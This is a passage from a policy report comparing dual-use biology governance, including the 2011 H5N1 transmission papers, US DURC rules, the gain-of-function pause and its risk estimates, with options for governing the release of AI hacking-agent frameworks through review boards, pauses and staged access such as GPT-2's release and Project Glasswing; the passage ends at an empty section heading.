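In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. The results could help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but they could also help someone make one. While officials argued about whether to publish them, the US government issued its first rules for what it calls dual-use research of concern (DURC). In 2026 Happe, Cito and Wachter proposed treating some hacking agents similarly. One difference is that software flaws are usually patched, while no update can protect people against a new strain of flu.

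### Advice to publish the conclusions without the methods

H5N1 did not pass easily between people, but it had killed about 60% of those who caught it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his team's results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to the journal Science. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent a similar paper to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both.

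The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review the papers. In 2005 the board had supported open publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. This time it advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board thought the possible harm outweighed the benefits.

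The advice was not binding. In NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need. The journals' editors agreed to consider shortened papers only if such a system existed.

### The sharing system that nobody built

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they agreed to publish the full results later and to extend a voluntary pause in this kind of research. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), the group decided that redacting the two papers was not viable, because a system for sharing the redacted details would have had to be created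 and regulated quickly, under the laws of many countries.

The board asked about the system when it met again in March, and officials said they had not found one. They still had not found one by November. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes the choice as "binary", between publishing openly and restricting the work severely, for example by classifying it.

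Restricting a paper can also make it harder to share legally. In the rules it issued that March, the US government warned that limiting publication may trigger export controls. Developers who send hacking tools privately to foreign testers have a similar problem.

### The reversal and the two votes

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It also heard new evidence about the virus in nature, clarifications from the researchers and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

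NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains both sides of the split. The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the viruses appeared to have both properties. So they disagreed partly about a fact, which 18 well-informed people could not settle in two days.

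They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help health agencies watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so the findings could distract from more important changes. They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread.

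The majority's other main argument was that countries share information about flu because they expect others to do the same, and that US redaction could damage this cooperation. That risk is serious, but it would come with any redaction, even one the whole board thought necessary, so it has little bearing on whether this particular paper was safe to publish.

The vote was also a poor test of whether members preferred openness to vetted access, because vetted access was not available. A member who wanted foreign health agencies to have the details had to support releasing the details to everyone. The majority still wanted a sharing system for future papers, and said that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information on making a virus both deadly and airborne.

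CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reports that one member complained about how the meeting had been handled. NIH's director accepted the recommendation to publish anyway. He wrote in *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (Collins, 2012) that the health secretary agreed and that Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law.

### When publishing counts as exporting

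The Dutch government had learned about the risk from the debate in the US, and had only one legal way to stop publication. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) describes how the government told Fouchier to apply for an export licence under European rules meant to prevent the spread of weapons. Those rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier argued that the exemption applied and that the demand was censorship. But he had also presented the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds more like applied research.

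Fouchier first planned to publish without an export licence. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* puts the possible penalty at six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied for a licence on 24 April 2012, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012), and the government granted it within days. Nature and Science published the full papers in May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

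Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 because Erasmus had received its licence and so had nothing to sue about. This left future scientists without a settled answer on what "basic research" meant or whether the government had the right to demand a licence.

An export licence is an awkward way to control information. In an interview with Arms Control Law, van der Bruggen said that a paper in a purely Dutch journal would formally need no licence, though people abroad could read it online within minutes. By the same reasoning, a conference talk or an email might need a licence. Fouchier announced the first results in Malta before any official asked for a licence.

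The interview also shows that a careful project can reach publication before anyone considers what readers might do with it. Fouchier had followed the laboratory safety rules of two countries and had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen says that nobody accused him of breaking these rules. They mostly governed the virus, while the later dispute was about the information. Researchers who build hacking agents also overlook what readers might do with their work. Most papers in the audit by Happe and Cito included safeguards for the experiment, but few included any against misuse by others.

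### The US rules of 2012, 2014 and 2024

The US government released its *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second review began. It defines DURC as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could misuse. The misuse must be direct and pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

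Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies had to look for DURC among the projects they funded. The US government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) gave universities and other institutions duties of their own from September 2015. A project went through these steps:

1. The lead researcher told the institution's review committee about any work with one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or highly pathogenic bird flu.
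2. The committee decided whether the work might have any of seven listed effects. These included making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment.
3. If so, the committee assessed the risks and decided whether the project met the definition of DURC. It had 30 days to inform the funding agency, even if the answer was no.
4. For a DURC project, the committee weighed the expected benefits against the risks and drafted a risk-mitigation plan within 90 days. The agency then had 60 days to settle the final version, and the work was supposed to wait for its approval.
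5. The plan also covered communication: what the researchers would publish, when, and possibly to whom.
6. The committee reviewed the plan at least once a year while the work continued.

The committee needed at least five members, and anyone involved in the project or with a financial interest in it had to step aside. A plan could include changing the experiment, adding safety measures or testing whether existing medicines worked against the altered agent. If that was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop paying for it. The DURC label did not require anyone to abandon the work or keep it secret.

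Under the rules, a US institution that received federal life-science funding had to review all its work with the 15 agents, including privately funded projects, and could lose its funding if it didn't comply. An institution without such funding was only encouraged to do the same.

As concern about this kind of research continued, the White House paused new funding for some of it in October 2014. Ten years later it issued a broader policy, the *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which took effect on 6 May 2025. Virginia Tech's *U.S. Government Releases Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) explains that the new policy combined the DURC rules with a separate system for enhanced pandemic pathogens.

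The 2024 policy has two categories. Category 1 still pairs a list of agents with a list of outcomes, and researchers must declare such work in their funding proposals. Category 2 depends more on what the resulting pathogen could do. According to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, it covers work on any pathogen if researchers could reasonably expect the work to produce one with pandemic potential, which means a pathogen that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease.

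The Center for Health Security (2025) called the policy a major step towards preventing accidents and misuse. Executive Order 14292, a presidential order on dangerous research, disrupted the policy almost from the start. The University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* lists the order as taking effect one day before the policy.

### How the DURC test works on agent frameworks

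The first step in the DURC procedure is the hardest to copy for agent frameworks, because they contain nothing as easy to identify as Ebola virus in a biologist's freezer. A list of risky functions that included network scanning would cover thousands of harmless programs that administrators use every day.

A list of effects would be more useful. It might include attacking many organisations at once without human approval, writing exploits for unpatched flaws, or damaging industrial equipment. This is closer to Category 2, which covers what the finished pathogen could do. But a framework's abilities can jump when users connect a new model, as happened with cochise, whereas a pathogen's abilities do not jump because another laboratory has released a better one. A committee could correctly decide that a framework has none of the listed effects, and that decision could be wrong a year later even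 if the code had not changed.

The "directly misapplied" standard separates some frameworks quite well. Hermes Agent and DeepSeek Harness would probably not meet it, because attackers had to add their own skills or plugins, but the Red Team version of DeepSeek Harness would. This matches the case for withholding the attack plugin but not the general framework.

However, the standard excludes almost no offensive frameworks. A criminal can use ARTEX, for example, without modifying it. Coverage then depends on whether the threat is significant and has broad consequences, and the definition doesn't quantify either.

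The board's 2012 draft report offers a more detailed test for research whose publication might need limits. The test has four criteria: the work could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. A study need not meet all four. ARTEX arguably did, given how soon attackers used it, how little skill it needed and how slowly many organisations install patches. But most working offensive frameworks would get a similar result, so the test is more useful for flagging risk than for distinguishing between frameworks.

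It also largely leaves out prior availability. The board's accompanying questions cover whether the information is "novel", but not how easily each group could get something equivalent. That omission may be tolerable for an unusual virus, but when a framework has four or five free competitors, prior availability can determine whether publication changes anything.

A policy for AI agents modeled on the US DURC rules would also miss some projects, because those rules work through research funding. ARTEMIS came partly from two US universities, where a funding rule could work. ARTEX came from a developer who published on GitHub, and public accounts mention no grant. CyberStrikeAI ended up with a Chinese company. The policy would therefore have covered ARTEMIS, whose researchers measured what their agent could do, but not ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, whose owners withdrew them after attacks.

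Reviewing work before it starts can leave plenty of time to agree on how to publish a dangerous result. NIH funded Fouchier's project four or five years before the Malta announcement. A research team applying for money to build a hacking agent could likewise agree in advance which parts it will withhold. But some developers build frameworks in their spare time, without a proposal for anyone to review. The official deadlines also give a committee and an agency a total of 150 days to agree on a plan, which is slow for software. ARTEX was officially available for about half that time.

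A flu paper gives instructions, but a reader still needs a laboratory and training to follow them. Happe and colleagues point out that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, while running a ready-made language model costs very little. Publishing a framework's code is closer to handing out the finished product, so the decision about the code matters more than the decision about the accompanying paper, though the worst outcome is far smaller than a pandemic.

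### What a review board for hacking agents would need to ask

Happe and colleagues want researchers to borrow from DURC anyway. They suggest that the most dangerous capabilities may need oversight similar to biological safety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Review boards with a specific mandate would judge the proliferation risk before publication. In their example, the developers of a research model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own would not publish it and would test it only in isolation.

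That example is fairly easy, because few legitimate users need such a model. A board would find it harder to judge a framework that equally helps people testing a hospital's security and people attacking it. A more useful part of the proposal for these cases would have conferences and journals require a structured assessment. Authors would describe how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether they can reverse the release, and how easily others can deploy it. Happe and colleagues also want tool-makers to test at least two models, so that readers can tell what the framework contributes.

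Existing ethics boards are poorly suited to do this. Universities set them up mainly to protect research participants, and Happe and Cito note that testing an agent in an isolated laboratory usually doesn't trigger a review. They found nine papers that might have needed a review but didn't report one. A tenth mentioned a screening that found no full review was necessary. A board could also review the risks to participants thoroughly and still approve an experiment without considering who will download the code.

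A board would have to ask different questions to judge proliferation. The questions listed below are this report's own, and they add prior availability, which the proposed assessment leaves out.

| Question for the developer | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| What does the framework add to the best free alternative? | The same model run in both, on the same targets and for the same time |
| Who gains most from it? | Trials in which novices and professionals work with and without it |
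| What happens when users connect a stronger model? | Tests with a weak model and the strongest one available |
| Which parts help attackers most? | Results with those parts removed |
| How soon can defenders benefit? | The number of flaws that trial users found and actually repaired |
| What can the developer still control after release? | A list of the parts that stay on the developer's servers, and a plan for responding to misuse |

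For ARTEMIS, a board could have partly answered the first question from the GPT-5 comparison with Codex, but ARTEMIS had run for much longer. The board could have asked for a second comparison with equal running times, which would have cost about $180 at the GPT-5 version's hourly rate. If repeated runs of Codex had done as well as ARTEMIS, publication would have added little for legitimate or malicious users. If they had done much worse, the board would have had good reason to spend more time on the other questions.

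Members of a review board may disagree even when they have good evidence. The flu board had detailed papers, access to the scientists who wrote them and a secret briefing, and a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. The board conceded in its draft report that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments". A board for hacking agents should therefore publish its votes and the minority's reasons, as the flu board did, so that people can later judge from new evidence which side had the better arguments.

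The board's membership would also matter. A university gains prestige when its researchers publish, so its committee may be too lenient. A government office may care more about security than about small companies that need free tools. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a small permanent advisory board after the H5N1 dispute. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen, who favoured the board, objected that both offices belonged to the government and that dual use involves more than exports.

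The workload looks manageable for academic research. Happe and Cito found 54 papers in about three and a half years, and 27 of them released code or attack prompts. Even if their search missed half of the field, one shared board could probably review every planned release. Conferences could make its opinion a condition of acceptance, since all six security conferences that Happe and Cito examined can already reject a paper on ethical grounds. But authors can put a preprint and its code online before any conference reviews them. Among the 54 papers, 68% of those in the preprint group released code or prompts, compared with 40% of the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

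Independent developers would have to come to the board voluntarily. Some might, if review were free and took no more than a couple of weeks. A developer who sincerely objects to misuse, as Autumn-27 claimed to, has a reason to want a second opinion before publishing. But those who don't care will publish anyway, and a board that depends on grants or conferences for its leverage can't stop them.

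## The pause on gain-of-function research funding

Unlike a review board, which judges one project at a time, the US government stopped new funding for a whole class of virus experiments in October 2014 while it worked out how to judge them. The pause lasted just over three years. What the government did in that time is relevant to developers of agent frameworks, who also have to make decisions before anyone has good numbers.

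### A term that covers too much

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines it as altering infectious agents or toxins so that they cause more disease, spread more easily or infect new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. The H5N1 ferret experiments are a well-known example.

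The term also covers much safer work. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, notes that researchers use gain-of-function methods to increase vaccine yields and to study human viruses in animals. Even some strong supporters of the pause disliked the term. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, preferred "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning new microbes that would probably harm people and spread efficiently among them.

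The argument over how to define gain-of-function research was partly tactical. According to Rozell, supporters of the pause accused opponents of stretching the definition to make any restriction look unreasonable. But it was also scientifically difficult to tell in advance whether an experiment belonged in the restricted class, because nobody could reliably predict which genetic changes would make a virus more dangerous.

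### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

Flu researchers had already tried a voluntary pause. In early 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 papers, an international group agreed to stop experiments that might help the virus spread between mammals. They announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

In 2014, the government paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the respiratory tract. It also asked scientists who already had public or private funding for such projects to stop them voluntarily. Researchers could still test natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more harmful or better at spreading in this way. Disease surveillance and vaccine development continued.

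NIH had more than 250 active projects with one of these viruses in the title, and Lipsitch and Inglesby report that the pause affected 18 of them. Researchers were already negotiating with NIH over which of the 18 fell within the definition and which could resume.

### Two estimates of the same risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby backed their case for the pause with a calculation. US reports from 2004 to 2010 recorded four infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. (A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year.) That is about 0.2% a year. Models of flu outbreaks suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global epidemic. Multiplying the two gives:

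0.2% × (5% to 60%) = roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year

They then estimated the deaths, assuming that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's roughly 7 billion people, as in past flu pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They report a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but these inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million is presumably a slip, because their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year fits a lower bound of 17 million.

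Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 experiments, answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident reports but adjusted them for the precautions at his own laboratory in Rotterdam, where ten people had access. He concluded that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once every 33 billion years. A 0.1% yearly chance means once every 1,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 33 million.

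The table shows each part of the gap. The objections come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's assumption | Factor by which it lowers the risk | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count, and the risk is measured per worker | About 14 | There is no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
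| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs make the laboratory safer | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccines protect the staff | About 3 | They may not work against an altered virus |
| Staff take an antiviral drug after any exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest a factor of 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine reduces a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | This also depends on noticing the exposure |
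| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what might happen in people |

The factors multiply to about 39 million, which matches the gap apart from rounding. The two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap, measured in powers of ten.

Leaving out the bacterial infections does not rule out a rate close to the original 0.2% a year. If nobody has observed an event in N years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is 0.15% a year.

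A bigger problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards as if they failed independently. Drug treatment and quarantine both fail if nobody notices the exposure, and Rozell cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of laboratory escapes would go undetected. If the figure is 5% and vaccination alone does little to stop a worker spreading the virus, then treatment, reduced shedding and quarantine together can lower the risk by a factor of at most 20, instead of the 50,000 in Fouchier's calculation. That change alone reduces his estimate from 33 billion years to about 13 million.

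Accidents can also happen after dangerous material leaves the laboratory that has the safeguards. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved such material out of containment because they believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Vaccinating those staff would not have protected the people who received it.

Fouchier's estimate is therefore not credible, but this does not make Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate right. That estimate assumes that a virus would spread like an ordinary pandemic flu and still kill 60% of the people it infected. Fouchier objected that the 60% figure came from confirmed cases and probably missed mild ones, though Lipsitch and Inglesby saw little evidence of many missed cases. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* also notes that none of the 11 infections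 in the accident reports, across all safety levels, killed anyone or spread to another person.

### What a single expected value leaves out

At a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier said he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell thinks Fouchier had a point about expected values. A 0.1% chance of 999 deaths has the same expected number of deaths as a 99.9% chance of one death, but few people would treat them as the same policy problem.

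A risk that looks tolerable for one laboratory may be unacceptable for the whole field. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that, as of 2017, were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had a 0.01% to 0.1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be about 1.4% to 13%. Similarly, a framework developer who counts only the harm from one release may overlook an unacceptable risk from all releases combined.

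An assumption that lowers the estimated risk of an experiment can also lower its estimated benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby assume that only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets would be dangerous to people. This reduces the expected harm from an accident by three quarters, but it also means that health agencies using the experiments to identify dangerous strains would be wrong three times out of four.

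Developers could easily repeat Fouchier's mistake about safeguards. Suppose model providers turn away 90% of attackers, security software stops 90% of the remaining attacks, and quick patching defeats 90% of the rest. If these protections fail independently, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. But a company that patches slowly may also have poor security software. If those two protections always fail together, one attack in 100 succeeds.

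All these virus estimates cover only accidents. They leave out the chance that somebody would use published methods to make the virus deliberately, which Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted experts to assess separately. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, notes that this chance is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what unpredictable people decide to do. Publishing an attack framework mainly creates this risk of deliberate misuse. But cyberattacks are common enough to count, so a few months of good records could improve an estimate for frameworks much more than one for pandemics.

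### What the assessment found

During the pause, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to independently assess the risks and benefits. NIH asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon could estimate only relative risk, meaning how much riskier one kind of experiment was than another. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that the basic data did not exist. The US had no complete record of laboratory accidents and did not know how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

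Gryphon found that human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. But the firm could find only one set of human-error measurements from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. For most errors it had to use rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

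Ritterson and Casagrande say plainly that they could not measure absolute risk, but some readers still took absolute numbers from the assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* attributes to it an estimate that US research had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, then multiplies this by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries. The result may still be a reasonable guess.

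Ritterson and Casagrande recommended a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, like the one US aviation has used since the 1970s. In 1974, an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people, weeks after another airline's plane had nearly crashed for the same reason and that airline had warned only its own pilots. They proposed spending $5 million a year on safety research and tracking, about a tenth of 1% of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute.

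The White House's January 2017 guidance for reviewing potential pandemic pathogen research did not include the database. The pause ended that December, when the US health department adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. A draft biosafety policy from August 2026 may address part of the data gap. In it, NIH (2026) proposes that the institutions it supports report any incident in a high-containment laboratory, including potential exposures, and that the rules cover natural pathogens as well as genetically altered ones.

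### The 2025 order and the policy now in force

In May 2025 Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices NIH issued that May and June to carry out the order. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

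The permanent rules took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2024 dual-use policies and the 2017 guidance. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review any project that might produce one of these outcomes and recommend whether to fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

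The 2025 suspension stays in effect until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the review system. Guidance for research institutions was due by mid-November 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The policy and the suspension therefore both appear to be in force at the end of 2026.

The definition is still in dispute. 虎嗅网 quotes Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of tighter controls, as saying that the policy could be too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the US should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

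### Did the pause improve anything?

The strongest argument for the 2014 pause is that it restarted a stalled debate. Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American in January 2015 that researchers had begun discussing these risks a decade earlier, then carried on with the experiments. The pause led to public meetings, an independent assessment and a review process. The pause was also narrow, since more than 90% of NIH's projects on these viruses could continue.

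The pause also encouraged some scientists to look for safer methods. Lipsitch and Galvani had argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that risky experiments are justified only if safer ones cannot provide the same benefits. At the December 2014 meeting, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the other H5N1 experiment, agreed that some research could use less dangerous viruses or study how viruses lose abilities instead of gaining them.

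Opponents replied that the government could have assessed the risks without stopping the work, and that a pause would damage laboratories and careers. The results partly support them. The assessment did not settle the argument over absolute risk, and the pause did not lead to the accident database. The US also controlled only its own funding, and Fouchier had European Union funding as well. Nobody seems to have measured how much useful research the pause delayed, so its harm is as uncertain as its benefit.

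On balance, the 2014 pause looks defensible, mainly because it was narrow, but the government made poor use of it. In those three years, the government could have started collecting the accident data that both sides needed. The 2025 suspension is harder to defend because it stopped more projects, many of which had little to do with pandemics.

### Could a pause work for agent frameworks?

A funding pause would not cover independent developers, and neither would rules modelled on the DURC policy. Even the strict policy of July 2026 bans purely computational research only if it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

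A dangerous virus can escape during an experiment, so preventing an accident means stopping the research. But an agent framework that runs only on an isolated practice network does little harm before publication, so its developer can delay the release and keep testing. That is much less disruptive than closing a laboratory.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the developer learns. Suppose a release is equally likely to produce a net benefit of $5 million or a net harm of $5 million. Its expected value is zero, which gives no reason to publish or withhold, and waiting a month without testing would not change that. If a month of tests could show which outcome to expect, the developer would publish only in the good case, and the expected value before subtracting the cost of waiting would rise to $2.5 million. If the tests were right only three times out of four, it would rise to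 $1.25 million.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes an equivalent framework during that month. Several free competitors to ARTEX are already online, so a pause on another similar tool would protect few people. A pause would be more useful for a framework that can do something no public one can, such as attacking industrial equipment without human help. The developer could use the time to answer the questions a review board would ask and to privately report the flaws the framework finds.

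A pause agreed to by many developers would be much harder to keep, because anyone with a computer and access to a model could ignore it. Developers who agree to one should decide in advance which tests would end it, since the flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted eight months and the 2025 suspension has already lasted about 19 months.

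## Staged release and vetted access, from GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

Staged release withholds only part of a technology, such as the largest version of a model, or withholds it only from some people, whereas a pause withholds it from everyone for a while. OpenAI made the method famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but is very weak by today's standards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI adapted the method for models that are good at hacking by letting selected defenders use them first.

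### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It released them one at a time because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the schedule.

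| Month in 2019 | Version published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code of a detector |

OpenAI delayed the larger versions so that it could study the smaller ones first and give others time to prepare, including the public, which would need to be a little more skeptical of what it read. A developer can achieve one of these aims without the other, because learning about misuse requires people to use the model and someone to notice what they do with it, while preparation requires outsiders to use the time well.

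OpenAI learned most from outside researchers who had private access. Two researchers at Cornell University showed readers hand-picked GPT-2 continuations of a New York Times article. Readers found the text credible about 66% of the time when it came from the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% of the time when it came from either of the two larger versions, similar to the rate for the real article. In a later test without hand-picked samples, credibility rose less with the step up to the largest version than with the step before it. This suggested that the last release, of the largest version, would add little to what people could already do with the version published in August.

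Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model quickly began to produce text reflecting each ideology, and the fine-tuning made its text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the first announcement, so publicly withholding a model may have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill. The monitoring was decent evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about anyone else, because OpenAI could not observe state agencies or sophisticated criminals on these forums. OpenAI knew that several governments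 had experimented with language models.

The preparations were modest. By November OpenAI had a detector that recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most accusations would be false on a website where machine-written text is rare. If a machine wrote 100 of a site's 10,000 posts, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 of the rest, so about five in six accusations would be false. OpenAI published the detector's code, although it acknowledged that people could use it to practise evading detection.

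### Copies and critics

Outsiders built similar models before OpenAI finished its staged release. Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a replica and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By November, OpenAI argued that withholding the last version would not stop motivated people, since it had already described the model and released smaller ones.

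Other critics thought withholding large models weakened the defence. Zellers and colleagues built a fake-news generator called GROVER, found that it was good at detecting its own output, and argued that researchers should release such generators to help defenders. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, because its best detector came from a different kind of model that could not generate text. This is the equal-uplift problem on a small scale, since the best tool for detecting fake text may also be the best at producing it.

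Staging GPT-2 had few drawbacks and produced useful research, but nobody can say how much harm it prevented, because nobody knows what people would have done with the largest version in February. A stage can also end before the developer wants it to. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

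### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies a preview of its new model, Claude Mythos, instead of releasing it to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a "head start".

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

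By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said all its customers would have models of this class within weeks. The planned head start was therefore probably around three months.

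Checks on users were meant to last longer than that. In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals. Models open to everyone block most cybersecurity work, but verified teams can apply for access with fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists three access levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026).

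Anthropic also shares some of the benefit without sharing the model. Since August, it has let customers of its Claude Security product have their code scanned by Mythos 5. They get no other access to Mythos, and a person must approve each patch (TNW, 2026).

### OpenAI's checks on individuals and teams

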